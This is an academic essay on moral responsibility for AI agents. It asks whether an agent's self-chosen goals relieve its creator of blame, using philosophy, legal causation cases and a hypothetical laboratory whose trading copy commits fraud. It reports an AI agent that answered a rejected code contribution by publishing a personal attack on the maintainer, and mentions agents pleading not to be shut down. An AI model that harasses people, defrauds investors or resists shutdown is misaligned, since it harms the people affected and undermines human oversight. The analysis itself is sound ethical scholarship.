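In *Computer systems* (2006), Johnson rejects any level of abstraction that separates a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it. She takes five conditions for an act from standard theories of action: the agent has internal mental states, including an intention to act; an outward event occurs; the internal states cause that event; the event has an effect; and the effect falls on someone who can be helped or harmed. She grants that computers plausibly meet the last four, since a signal from a computer can turn off a life-support machine. But in her view they fail the first because they have no mental states, and even if they had some, they would lack intentions that arise from freedom.

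Johnson thinks computers are not morally neutral in the way rocks are, because people make and deploy them on purpose. She thinks moral evaluation should cover the designer, the user and the machine together. However independently a future computer behaves, it will still be a product of human decisions. This is a good reason to keep examining the laboratory's responsibility. It is a weaker reason to think that the copy cannot choose, because many things that people deliberately bring into existence, including children, go on to make choices. Johnson's argument depends on the claim that machines lack the relevant freedom, which a defender of the copy would dispute.

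Hew (2015), in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, offers a more precise test, which traces what supplied a system's rules, then what supplied the rules of those suppliers, and so on. If every such chain reaches an outside human after a finite number of steps, the system is not a moral agent, and the humans at the ends of the chains hold all the responsibility. A mousetrap clearly fails this test. Hew argues that machine learning fails too, because although the system modifies itself, a human wrote the program that makes the modifications, and that program does not change. A system could pass only if some chain never reached an outside human, for instance because the system could rewrite whatever supplies its own rules.

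Hew also considers whether responsibility might dwindle if a person builds a machine that builds another machine, and so on for many generations. Suppose the last machine is a mousetrap, the same one the person could have built by hand. It would be absurd if the extra machines excused the person. This seems right, and it means a creator can't avoid responsibility just by adding machines in between. If the laboratory had built an agent whose only job was to build the trading copies, the laboratory would be no less responsible for them.

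The test is less convincing. It has to allow that an ordinary adult can be a moral agent even though her parents and teachers supplied many of her rules, so Hew counts her among the suppliers. But a trading copy that rewrites the notes in which it keeps its aims also seems to supply some of its own rules, and Hew would have to explain why only the adult's contribution counts. He would probably answer that people wrote the training procedure behind the copy's rewriting, but evolution and upbringing similarly lie behind the adult's contribution. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, likewise excuses machines because designers fix the beliefs and desires behind their choices, which raises the question of whether designed goals can be an agent's own.

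Hew also moves from the claim that the copy bears no responsibility for the fraud to the claim that the laboratory bears all of it. The second does not follow from the first, because it could be that nobody is to blame, as Matthias thought. To support the second claim, Hew relies on the principle that people who choose to use an unpredictable machine take on total responsibility for what it produces. That principle may be sound for liability, but it is too strong for blame, since it would condemn a laboratory that had taken a small, well-justified risk.

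### Whether blame requires feeling

Véliz excludes machines for a different reason. In the philosophy of mind, a *zombie* is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one, but has no experiences. Véliz argues that a zombie could not be a moral agent, because moral agents act for moral reasons, reasons must matter to those who act on them, and nothing matters to a being that cannot feel. If someone asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, the zombie may move, but Véliz doubts that it moves *because* of her pain, since it has never felt pain itself. She thinks today's algorithms resemble zombies in this respect, although they reproduce only some of what people do.

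Some of Véliz's claims about how algorithms behave are now outdated. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that algorithms need outside input to set themselves goals. People now change what language models do by arguing with them in plain English, and the agent that hopped around its monument had no task from a user. Véliz could reply that these systems only appear to respond to reasons, as a zombie would. But then behaviour isn't evidence for or against moral agency, and her whole case rests on the claim that acting for a moral reason requires feeling.

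Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that a moral agent needs four capacities (action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding) and that a being could have all four without any experience. To act intentionally, for example, an agent needs beliefs, desires and intentions. There is nothing it feels like to believe that Switzerland is a country, and a teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without any particular sensation of wanting. The agent does need information that it can use in memory and reasoning. Philosophers call this *access consciousness*, and a philosophical zombie, which functions like a person but has no experience, would have it.

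Semler's case is stronger for action than for moral understanding. Believing that Switzerland is a country is quite different from understanding why cruelty is wrong, and a being that had never suffered would plausibly miss something about cruelty. Fraud may be different. Much of what makes it wrong is false statements, broken trust and people losing money they never agreed to risk, and an agent might grasp all of that without knowing what pain is like. Véliz herself allows that someone who has never given birth can understand the pain of childbirth, because some experience of pain is enough. Whether a being with no experience at all could understand any wrong is an open question, and nobody has a test that would answer it for the trading copies.

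Himma adds that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can experience states such as pride and shame. This would matter even if Semler were right about the four capacities. People might find it pointless to reproach a copy that could not feel shame, even if it knew it had done wrong. But that would not obviously make the copy innocent. People blame the dead, who cannot feel shame either, although they once could.

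### Testing the conditions on current agents

A recent case shows that some of the conditions can be met without the others. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the programming library Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent. According to Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026), an opinion piece by the doctor and bioethicist Adam Schiavi, the agent then researched Shambaugh and published a personal attack on him on its blog. It presented a routine review as prejudice and tried to shame him into accepting the code. The person responsible for the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and told him that it had acted on its own with little oversight.

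If that person was telling the truth, the agent had a good deal of control, at least in the sense that it produced its own conduct. It pursued an aim through several steps and chose a means that nobody had given it. Someone could have switched it off, but that doesn't rule out control, since a person whom the police could arrest still controls their own acts. The case doesn't show whether the agent had control in Johnson's stricter sense, which requires intentions that arise from freedom.

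The agent could also use moral concepts, since it accused a reviewer of prejudice and used shame to apply pressure. Semler notes that some existing systems apply moral concepts accurately but does not think that simply using a concept is enough to possess it. A being that has the concept of unfairness should be able to apply it to any conduct, including its own, and the attack on Shambaugh is poor evidence that the agent could do this.

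It is also poor evidence of responsiveness to moral reasons. Fairness to Shambaugh was a reason not to publish, and it did not stop the agent. But a single failure cannot show that the agent lacks the capacity, because people who can respond to moral reasons often don't, and others blame them for it. Researchers would have to vary the reasons across many situations and see whether the agent's conduct changed with them. Asking a model would not be enough, because it may be able to explain why fraud is wrong without the explanation having much influence on what it does. Similarly, the study described earlier found that a model's stated preferences may not work as incentives.

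None of this shows whether the agent felt anything. Schiavi points out that a modern agent can simulate regret and plead not to be turned off, so neither an apology nor a plea would prove that it has feelings. Véliz concedes that she cannot prove that algorithms have no feelings, but thinks that anyone who claims they do must supply the evidence. If Véliz is right that blame requires feeling, nobody can currently establish that an agent is blameworthy, however it behaves. If Semler is right, behaviour and the processes behind it could in principle be enough, but the evidence on moral reasons is limited.

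Schiavi claims that an agent cannot truly bear a sanction, repair the damage, or ask forgiveness, and he calls blaming it anyway "responsibility laundering". He is partly right, but the agent could make some practical repairs. It could take down the post and publish a correction, and a trading copy with money in its account could refund some of its victims. However, there seems to be no assurance that the agent would lose something it cared about by paying or apologising.

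### Personhood by assignment

Some writers think the focus on inner capacities is a mistake. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Joel Leibo and three colleagues argue that communities decide, rather than discover, who is a person. They do so by assigning a bundle of rights and responsibilities, which they can split up to suit the problem. An AI could be subject to sanctions without having a vote, or be able to make contracts without anyone believing it conscious. Their main historical example is maritime law. Shipowners were often abroad or hidden behind other companies, so courts allowed claimants to sue the ship itself, which didn't require anyone to think it had a mind. If no owner came forward, the court could seize the ship and sell it to pay the debt.

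Leibo and colleagues are most concerned with agents that have no owner. An agent that earned enough to pay for its own servers could keep running for years after its owner died, and then harm someone. Requiring every agent to have a human sponsor would not fully solve this, because sponsors die, disappear or hide, and Leibo and colleagues expect this to happen often. They suggest that such agents could register as legal persons and hold capital or insurance, which a court could seize. They also recognize that an agent, unlike a person, could escape accountability by copying itself and starting again under a new name. Registration would therefore have to record which agent or person created each new agent.

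Their two models of registration give different results in the trading case. An *individualist* system would penalise the copy that committed the fraud and might let the other 199 keep trading. A *relational* system would also investigate which supervisors had failed and would scrutinise later agents of the same lineage more closely. The relational system seems better suited to copies that share their training, because they may all have the flaw that led one to commit fraud.

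Critics reply that an agent can't hold the debt if it can't suffer a sanction or make amends. Véliz calls locking up a robot "mere staging" because loss of freedom punishes only a being that values freedom, and Sparrow made a similar point about punishing weapons. The strength of this reply depends on the kind of debt. If a court empties the copy's account and gives the money to the victims, they have been paid, whatever the copy feels. Deleting a dangerous copy also protects people whether or not the copy minds. The critics have more of a point about deterrence and reform, which Leibo and colleagues also list among the purposes of sanctions. Deterrence doesn't require suffering, but the prospect of losing money or access must change what the agent does. Whether it does so for current models needs testing, and the finding about expressed preferences is not encouraging. Moral blame raises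 a separate problem, because a community can't make a copy understand what it did by assigning it a debt.

Even as a way to compensate victims, assigned personhood could help a creator more than it helps them. Leibo and colleagues propose a modern version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that an owner gave a slave to do business with, which capped the owner's liability at the fund's value. Suppose the copy holds $100,000 and its fraud costs the victims $1 million. If they can claim only the fund, they lose $900,000, and the laboratory has saved that amount by making the copy a legal person. So a rule that makes sense for an agent whose owner is dead could let a laboratory that still exists and is easy to find avoid paying. However, Leibo and colleagues recommend this kind of personhood mainly for cases where no responsible human can be identified, and they treat the accountability of companies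 that supply the underlying models as a prerequisite.

### Responsibility inside a fiction

Fisher, in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI* (2025), tries to keep the practical benefits of holding AI agents responsible without claiming that they really are responsible. On his view, an AI agent is a fictional individual, and its developers are its authors. It is a moral agent only according to the fiction, much as the living-room floor is lava according to a children's game. He thinks this can fill responsibility gaps. If an AI adviser in a psychiatric clinic recommends the wrong drug, and everybody has understood from the start that it is a fictional provider of care, then the psychiatrist and the health system take responsibility for its output.

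In that example, however, real people provide the accountability. The fiction may help by discouraging the psychiatrist and the patient from treating the adviser as an oracle, but it cannot be held accountable. If the trading copy were responsible under the laboratory's fiction, the victims would still need somebody outside the fiction to repay them. The developers also write the fiction, so they could write one that suited them. Fisher guards against part of this by holding that the moral burden returns to a developer who builds a system to deceive its users. He might say the same of a fiction that hid who was in charge. He also suggests that advanced agents may one day create other agents and become the storytellers. By his own account, such a storyteller would be a fictional character, so it's unclear how its authorship could relieve the people who made it of responsibility.

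### Goals of its own without the capacity for blame

An agent can have goals of its own and still meet few of the conditions for blame. Toddlers want things that nobody told them to want, but Semler denies that they are moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. Greater intelligence would not guarantee that an agent meets those conditions. Véliz cites the view that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable agent might have no interest in anyone's welfare.

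The laboratory trained its copies to form their own aims. That training did not in itself teach them to recognise fraud as wrong or to refrain from it for that reason, and the laboratory may not have tried to teach them this. If it did not try, the removal claim fails for these copies, because they chose the fraud but cannot bear the blame for it. The laboratory would also have to explain why it gave real money to agents that could choose their own ends but could not understand what was wrong with some of them.

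## How responsibility is shared when the created agent makes the harmful choice

Suppose one of the trading copies meets the conditions for blame. It understands why fraud is wrong and could have held back for that reason, but it cheats its investors anyway. The removal claim is most plausible here, because people already accept a similar claim about human beings. If a man leaves a ladder in his garden and a burglar uses it to reach a neighbour's window, the burglar, not the ladder's owner, committed the burglary.

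### A free choice by a second person

Lawyers call the burglar's act a *novus actus interveniens*, Latin for "new intervening act". The best-known version of the rule comes from Hart and Tony Honoré, whose book on legal causation is the main target of *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021). On their account, the law normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility for the result if a second person's intervention is "free, deliberate, and informed", the second person means to exploit the situation, and the two are not working together. The legal scholar Glanville Williams added that the second person must be old enough to be responsible, of sound mind, fully aware of what he is doing, and not under pressure from the first. Williams thought such a person replaces the first as the responsible actor.

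The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, endorsed the rule in *Kennedy (No 2)*. The defendant had supplied a drug to a user who injected himself and died, but had put no pressure on him to take it. The court held that an informed adult's voluntary decision starts a new chain of causation. The laboratory could argue similarly that although it supplied the account and the money, the copy knew what it was doing, nobody pressured it, and it used the opportunity for its own purpose.

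One reason for the rule comes from the philosophy of action, where some philosophers hold that an act under one person's control cannot also be another person's doing, so either the copy's will governed the fraud or the laboratory's did. Hart and Honoré relied more on how people explain events. As the legal philosopher John Gardner describes their view in an encyclopedia entry, *Causation in the Law*, someone who asks what caused a fire wants to know what was abnormal, not that there was oxygen in the room. A deliberate act that aims at the result is an especially good answer, so people who find one tend to stop looking further back. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support in experimental psychology for both the search for abnormalities and the special weight of choices.

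The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* reports that Honoré also had a moral reason for limiting how far back responsibility runs. People's sense of who they are depends partly on having successes and failures of their own. Without a limit, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to the parent, the teacher, the doctor and whoever paid the fees, since the student would have failed without them. A copy with aims of its own might have a similar claim to its record. If its best trades are its own achievement and not the laboratory's, its frauds would seem to be its own too.

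These reasons show why the copy's choice would matter, but not why it should cancel the laboratory's responsibility. Gardner makes this point about the rule in general. An account of a harm is clearly incomplete if it leaves out the second person, but it's less clear why including that person should mean leaving out the first. Critics of Hart and Honoré also doubt that a test for good explanations should decide who is responsible. "The copy cheated them" may satisfy a journalist who asks why the investors lost their money, but it may not satisfy a regulator who asks who should answer for the loss.

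The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that people often cause others to act voluntarily, so an act need not belong to only one person. He weighed how much of the explanation lies in the trigger against how much lies in the person who reacted to it. If a trivial remark sets off a violent attack, the explanation lies mostly in the attacker. He preferred the principle that the more "expectable" a reaction is, voluntary or not, the less likely it is to break the causal link between the earlier person and the harm. In the trading case, the result depends on whether the principle is applied to this one copy or to all the copies. Nobody would have expected this copy to cheat, since its risk was 1%, but the laboratory had every reason to expect that some copy would.

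Williams stated his principle in terms of the last person to exercise *human* autonomy, and Gardner notes that the criminal law treats only human intermediaries as capable of making someone's contribution indirect. Applied literally, the rule doesn't relieve the laboratory of responsibility, because the laboratory made the last human choice before the fraud. Anyone who thinks the laboratory's accountability is removed has to argue that the rule should extend to any agent that is relevantly like a human adult. That seems fair if the copy really has the relevant capacities, but then the rule's exceptions must apply too.

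### When the first person stays responsible

The clearest exception covers people whose job was to prevent the act that occurred. In *Reeves v Metropolitan Police Commissioner*, a prisoner whom the police knew to be a suicide risk killed himself in custody. The police argued that his own deliberate act had caused his death. Lord Hoffmann replied that once the police owed a duty to prevent the suicide, it was "self-contradictory" to say that their breach could not have caused the death because the prisoner killed himself. The court still took the prisoner's choice into account, holding him 50 per cent liable for his own death, according to The Independent's *Wednesday Law Report* (1999).

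The exception also covers harm to others. Thomson Reuters' report of *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018) describes a suspect who knocked into the claimant while resisting arrest. The suspect's decision to resist was voluntary, but it did not break the chain of causation, because the police had a duty to guard against exactly that.

A laboratory that gives real money to agents that might commit fraud seems a good candidate for such a duty. It knew about the risk, the investors probably did not, and it alone could freeze the accounts. But Lord Hoffmann called *Reeves* a rare case, and people do not generally have a duty to stop other adults from doing wrong. The creator's duty therefore needs its own justification. That justification cannot be that the laboratory is responsible for whatever its copies do, because the duty is supposed to explain why the laboratory is responsible.

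A second person's free choice also gives less protection to someone who prompted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists many ways of influencing others for which the law can hold people responsible, including encouraging, coercing, deceiving, and providing opportunities. Gardner suggests that people bear more of the risk of what they give others a *reason* to do than of what they merely give them an *opportunity* to do. In his example, a burglary brings a police officer to the victim's house, and the officer steals a wallet while pretending to look for clues. The burglar gave the officer an opportunity, but courts would be unlikely to hold the burglar responsible for the stolen wallet.

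The English case of *Wallace* shows how one person can give another a reason to act. A woman poured acid over her former lover as he slept. He survived in constant pain, with no prospect of improvement, and eventually asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where doctors confirmed he was of sound mind before ending his life. The trial judge thought these decisions had broken the chain of causation. The Court of Appeal disagreed and left the jury to decide whether suicide had been a reasonably foreseeable result of the attack. *Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that the death was as much the attacker's doing as the victim's, because only overwhelming pressure could have made him choose it. The jury nevertheless convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

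The laboratory did nothing like this to its copies. It gave them money and freedom, which are opportunities, so in this respect it looks more like the burglar than the woman with the acid. But unlike the burglar, who had no idea that the officer was a thief, the laboratory had estimated the probability that a copy would become one. It had also trained the copies and so helped shape what they would treat as a reason, an influence the burglar never had over the officer.

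The first person can also remain responsible because they intended the harm. In *Field*, a man who stood to inherit from his victim secretly drugged him for months, hoping to drive him to suicide, and later encouraged him to drink himself to death. The victim knew he was drinking whisky, but the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction because the victim did not know why the other man was pouring it. *Novus Actus and Beyond* finds this strained and offers a simpler reason. Courts usually require a harm to be foreseeable because otherwise the person had no reason to act differently, but someone who intends the harm already has that reason. A laboratory that trained its copies to defraud people therefore could not defend itself by arguing that they did so willingly. The laboratory in the example didn't want any frauds, so it cannot be held responsible on the basis of intention, although the known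 risk did give it a reason to act differently.

Finally, the rule does not apply if the second person cannot make a free and informed choice. In one English case, as Gardner tells it, a government department took young offenders to the seaside, where they vandalised some yachts. Because they were young offenders and their behaviour was fairly predictable, the law of civil wrongs could hold the department responsible. He notes that a criminal court would treat the department as the direct cause only if it had, for example, drugged the offenders or tricked them into thinking that someone wanted the yachts smashed.

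### A dilemma for the creator

These exceptions create a dilemma for a creator who wants to blame the agent's choice. Either the copy can be responsible for the fraud or it can't.

If the agent can't, its choice does not relieve anyone else of responsibility. The law has long dealt with people who do harm through an *innocent agent*, such as someone they have hypnotised or deceived. Gardner puts the innocent agent in the same category as a spring-gun, a trap that shoots whoever sets it off, and adds that it makes no difference if the mechanism leaves something to chance, as with one bullet in six chambers. On this comparison, the laboratory's 200 trading copies are like spring-guns that it set, each with one bullet in a hundred chambers.

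Even if the copy can be responsible, the laboratory may still fall under an exception, either because it had a duty to guard against fraud or because it knowingly supplied the means. To establish that it is not accountable, the laboratory would therefore have to show both that the copy is a real agent and that none of the exceptions applies.

The dilemma is a good answer to anyone who thinks that independence *automatically* removes responsibility, but it doesn't show that every creator is to blame. People who act through innocent agents normally want the harm, and the laboratory did not. The comparison with the spring-gun shows only that nothing stands between the release and the investors' losses, not that the release was wrong. A laboratory that took due care and ran a justified risk would escape blame whichever kind of thing the copy is. Its defence would be the care it took, as it would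 be for a kettle manufacturer, and not the copy's independence.

The second half of the dilemma also leaves open whether the creator falls under an exception. Suppose a creator tested an agent thoroughly, found no sign of dishonesty, and handed all control over to it years ago. The agent understands right and wrong as well as any adult, and after decades of honest trading it commits a fraud. The creator had no particular risk to guard against, no remaining power over the agent, and no part in prompting the act. The removal claim seems right about the fraud itself in this case, which is very different from that of a laboratory that releases 200 copies after estimating how many will cheat.

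Partly responsible agents pose a different problem, because they fit neither the case where the agent is responsible nor the case where it isn't. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles Ltd*, an employee injured by his employer's negligence later killed himself. The House of Lords thought that he was not legally insane but was not "fully responsible" either, since he would not have done it without the injury. It held that his death fell within the scope of the employer's duty. A copy that grasped some moral reasons but responded to them unreliably might be in a similar middle position, and *Corr* suggests that its partial responsibility need not relieve its creator of responsibility.

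*Corr* is an imperfect guide, since the employer's own wrong had damaged the man's capacity to choose, while the laboratory never took away a capacity that the copy already had. Still, the case raises the question of whether one party's share of responsibility reduces the other's. If the copy is, say, 40% responsible, the laboratory is left with 60% only if there is a fixed amount of responsibility for each harm. *Reeves* seems to support that kind of sum, since the court split liability in half, but there are good reasons to doubt that the amount is fixed.

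### Full responsibility without sole responsibility

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued that being *fully* responsible for something is different from being *solely* responsible for it. Kiener quotes his remark that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie", with a smaller slice for each person who joins in. Zimmerman's reason is that only an excuse or a justification can reduce someone's responsibility, and another person's wrongdoing is neither. Kaiserman calls dividing responsibility this way the *pie fallacy*. He holds that how responsible a person is for an outcome depends only on facts about that person, the outcome, and the relations between them.

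In the standard example, two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed. If an assassin who acts alone is fully responsible for a death, adding a second assassin can hardly halve his responsibility. Otherwise a gang could reduce each member's responsibility to almost nothing by recruiting enough people.

Compensation, unlike responsibility, has a fixed total, which probably explains part of the appeal of treating responsibility as a pie. If the fraud costs the investors $1 million, they should not recover $2 million, so whatever one party pays reduces what they can still claim from the other. But the law does not always divide the compensation in advance. Gardner describes the common-law default as *joint and several liability*, under which everyone who made a substantial contribution is liable for the whole sum. The investors could claim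 the full $1 million from the laboratory, whatever share a court thought the copy should bear. The 50% in *Reeves* divided the cost of a death between the police and the man who died, which does not imply that the police had been only half as careless.

Unlike the two lethal bullets, neither the release nor the fraud would have been enough without the other, so they are more like two bullets that kill only together. Whether each assassin is then less responsible is disputed. Kiener follows the philosopher Sara Bernstein in thinking that responsibility is proportionate to a person's causal contribution, and that the size of the contribution depends on one's theory of causation. Each of these assassins did less than one whose bullet was enough if causing something means transferring energy to it, but more if it means making a difference, because the victim would have lived if either had missed.

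The removal claim does not depend on settling this. If the laboratory had instead released 200 ordinary trading programs, each with a 1% annual chance of a software fault that wiped out its investors' money, something else would again have to go wrong before anyone lost money, and the laboratory would have the same control and foresight. If needing a further cause makes the laboratory less responsible for the fraud, it should make it equally less responsible for the fault. Any such reduction therefore does not come from the copy being a responsible agent. A defender of removal must hold that a choice weakens the link between the release and the loss in a way that an equally likely fault does not. Hart and Honoré believed this about human choices, and the disagreement over the removal claim largely depends on whether they were right.

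Kiener thinks AI produces too much responsibility, a situation he calls *responsibility abundance*. His view is easier to understand if several people can be fully responsible at once. In his example of a self-driving car crash, the responsible parties include the engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants and the user. By responsibility he means answerability, which he treats as all or nothing, so even a tiny contribution makes someone fully answerable. A larger contribution makes the obligation to answer stricter and may justify asking that person first. By this standard, the investors should ask the laboratory for answers before they ask the firm that designed its trading screens.

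Kiener worries about singling people out arbitrarily because holding everyone answerable is impractical. This worry is less pressing in the trading case than in his car crash example, because one organisation decided to release the copies. The problem may return inside the laboratory, where hundreds of employees may have contributed to the training.

Kiener also describes people who would have caused a harm if someone else had not caused it first. Suppose that a safety system written by one engineer would have malfunctioned and crashed a car, but a glitch in the owner's settings crashed it before the system came into play. Only the owner must answer for the crash. Similarly, a laboratory might defend itself by saying that a rival was about to release similar agents, so the investors would have lost their money anyway. On Kiener's view, the rival is then the pre-empted backup, and the laboratory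 that released the agents is the one that must answer for the losses.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, reach a similar result from a stricter definition of responsibility. They count a party as responsible for a harm only if it could have guaranteed that the harm would not happen, whatever the others did later. Suppose two factories on a river each have 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. The first factory dumps its load, and the second, knowing this, dumps its own. Under this definition neither factory is responsible, because the first could not stop the second from dumping, and the first load was already enough to kill the fish when the second had to decide.

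But the first factory could have refrained, and then the second would clearly have been responsible for any dead fish. Jiang and Naumov call the first factory *second-order responsible*, meaning responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. They prove that if a number of parties each act once, in sequence, at least one of them is always responsible at some order no higher than the number of parties. Two laboratories that could each ruin the same market with their agents would be in the position of the factories, and the one that released first would be second-order responsible even though the other could also have ruined the market.

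In the trading case, the first order is enough. The laboratory could have kept every copy switched off, which would have guaranteed that none committed fraud. If the copy counts as a party too, it could have avoided this fraud by trading honestly. In that case both are responsible, and neither's responsibility reduces the other's.

### Measuring degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to put numbers on all this. They start from the idea that an act causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it, either as things actually were or after some other facts had been changed. They then count the changes. If *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to be different before the act became decisive, the degree of responsibility is

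1 / (*k* + 1).

If the act is not a cause at all, the degree is 0.

Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters is decisive, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, no supporter's vote is decisive until five others switch sides, so *k* is 5 and each scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 1,001–0, each scores 1/501.

The fraud would not have happened if either the release or the copy's choice had been absent, so *k* is 0 for both, and the laboratory and the copy each score 1. Their scores can total 2 because, as *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out, these degrees lie between 0 and 1 but do not behave like probabilities. The six supporters in the 6–5 election, for example, have a total of 6.

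If two copies cheat, neither copy's choice is decisive for the outcome "at least one copy commits fraud this year", because the other would have cheated anyway. Each scores 1/2 for that outcome, and if ten had cheated, each would score 1/10. The laboratory's score stays at 1 in both cases, because there would have been no fraud without the release. On this measure, additional wrongdoers can reduce one another's responsibility for there being any fraud, but not the creator's.

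Zimmerman would presumably object to the dilution. Two assassins with lethal bullets would score 1/2 each, although he holds that both are fully responsible, and the 1/6 in the 11–0 election seems to divide responsibility among the voters. The objection has some force regarding moral responsibility, but it does not affect the comparison between the laboratory and a single cheating copy, where the measure does not reduce the responsibility of either.

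A more serious limitation is that the score depends on what the model includes. In Chockler and Halpern's example, two children throw rocks at a bottle, and the child whose rock arrives first scores 1/2 or 1, depending on how much detail the model includes about whose rock hit. The trading case has the same problem. If the release were modelled as 200 separate decisions, one for each copy, and two copies cheated, the two decisions that released them would score only 1/2 each and the other 198 would score 0. If the model includes the electricity supply, the power company also scores 1, because the copies could not have traded without power.

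The laboratory and the power company differ mostly in what they knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate *degree of blame*, the degree of responsibility that a party should have expected its act to have, given its information beforehand. To calculate it, one multiplies the degree of responsibility in each situation the party considered possible by that situation's probability, then adds up the results. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The man with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

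For the laboratory, take the outcome "at least one fraud in the first year". If any copy would cheat, the release is decisive and scores 1. If none would, it scores 0. With the 87% chance worked out earlier, the degree of blame is

(0.87 × 1) + (0.13 × 0) = 0.87.

The power company had probably never heard of the copies and gave the possibility of fraud almost no weight, so its degree of blame is close to 0. The copy that cheated knew what it was about to do, so its degree of blame for its own fraud is close to 1, but this does not reduce the laboratory's degree of blame.

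The laboratory's figure depends heavily on what it believed:

| Belief about each copy's annual risk of fraud | Laboratory's degree of blame for at least one fraud |
|---|---|
| 1%, with the copies independent of one another | 0.87 |
| 1%, with either all the copies cheating or none | 0.01 |
| 0.1%, independent | 0.18 |
| 0.001%, independent | 0.002 |

As the last row shows, a laboratory could get a low degree of blame through wishful thinking. Chockler and Halpern address this by allowing the calculation to use what a party *should* have believed. In their example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. Judged by his actual beliefs, the doctor's degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that he should have checked, and judged by the beliefs he would then have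 had, his degree of blame is high. Likewise, a laboratory that guessed 0.001% when proper tests would have shown 1% would go from 0.002 to 0.87. The choice between the two sets of beliefs has to be made outside the calculation, and the two sides in a real dispute would often disagree about it.

Chockler and Halpern's measure of "blame" also covers less than the word usually means. They deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, and they accept that moral judgements need both. They give the example of President Truman, who was partly responsible by their definitions for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but whose decision can't be judged without considering what else he could have done. A laboratory that built its copies to steal, with the same 87% chance that at least one would succeed, would also score 0.87, as would a hospital that introduced an excellent treatment with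 an 87% chance of severely harming at least one of its thousands of patients.

A second calculation can account for the alternatives. With the fixed, lawful goals considered earlier, the laboratory would have scored 0.18, as shown in the table, so choosing independent goals raised its score by 0.69. The difference is closer to what the laboratory's critics care about, but it leaves out how large the frauds were likely to be and what anyone gained from the copies' independence. Without that information, nobody can say whether the extra risk was reasonable.

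## Whether designed goals belong to the agent or to its designer

The claim that an agent's own goals remove its maker's accountability looked strongest for an agent that understands right and wrong as well as any adult and whose maker gave up control years ago. But the maker gave that agent its first desires and shaped what it would count as a reason. If the fraud grew out of those desires, it may be more a delayed effect of the maker's choice than the agent's own choice. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, using thought experiments in which one person designs another.

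### Ernie and Professor Plum

The best-known story is Alfred Mele's, which King (2015), in *Manipulation Arguments and the Moral Standing to Blame*, quotes. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, which means that its state at any moment, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. She knows the laws and the present state, so she can calculate what each possible arrangement of atoms would lead to. She assembles a zygote in a woman called Mary, and it grows into Ernie, a man with ideal self-control. Thirty years later Ernie thinks carefully, judges that a certain act is best, and does it, which brings about the event Diana wanted. Suppose the act is a murder for selfish reasons. The argument then runs:

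1. Ernie is not responsible for the murder, because of how Diana produced him.
2. Ernie does not differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible for anything.

Mele's argument is against *compatibilism*, the view that people can be responsible even if determinism is true. Mickelson argues that it was invalid as Mele first stated it. Ernie may lack responsibility because he had no hand in making himself the kind of person he is, and that would be just as true in a universe where some events happen by chance. If so, a laboratory could not make its agents responsible merely by adding randomness to them.

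Derk Pereboom argues for a similar conclusion using four cases, in each of which Professor Plum kills a man called White for personal advantage. In Case 1, neuroscientists control Plum's brain with a radio-like device. Just before he starts to reason, they press a button that makes his reasoning so egoistic that he decides to kill. In Case 2, they programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason egoistically and have left him alone since. In Case 3, his family and community trained him to reason that way. In Case 4, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic universe. According to a summary published by IEET, a technology ethics institute, Plum's decision meets the various compatibilist conditions for responsibility in every case. Pereboom thinks that Plum is plainly not responsible in Case 1 and that no difference between one case and the next is big enough to make him responsible.

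A laboratory that trains an agent and then leaves it alone is closer to Cases 2 and 3 than to Case 1, while someone who rewrites an agent's instructions partway through a task is closer to Case 1.

Compatibilists have two replies. The *hard-line* reply is that Ernie and Plum are still responsible. McKenna (2014) defends it against Pereboom in *Resisting the manipulation argument* and admits that it means resisting an attractive intuition. One way to resist is to start with the last case and work backwards. It isn't obvious that the ordinary man in Case 4 is innocent, and if the steps between the cases are as small as Pereboom says, it isn't obvious in Case 1 either. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, John Martin Fischer takes a similar view of Ernie. He thinks that even if Ernie's parents had conceived him with a specific plan for what he would do at thirty, their plan would be irrelevant to whether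 he was responsible for doing it. A hard-liner therefore has to accept that a man can deserve blame for a murder that someone else planned before he was born.

The *soft-line* reply is that design makes a relevant difference, so Ernie can be innocent while ordinary people remain responsible. This verdict on Ernie is easier to believe, but it means that two men with identical minds and lives could differ in guilt because of what somebody intended thirty years earlier. A soft-liner also has to say how much design is too much, since many parents raise a child to take over the family business. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) avoids some of this difficulty by taking the soft line only on Case 1, where the button interferes with Plum's agency directly, but this leaves open the cases that most resemble training an AI.

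### What Diana answers for

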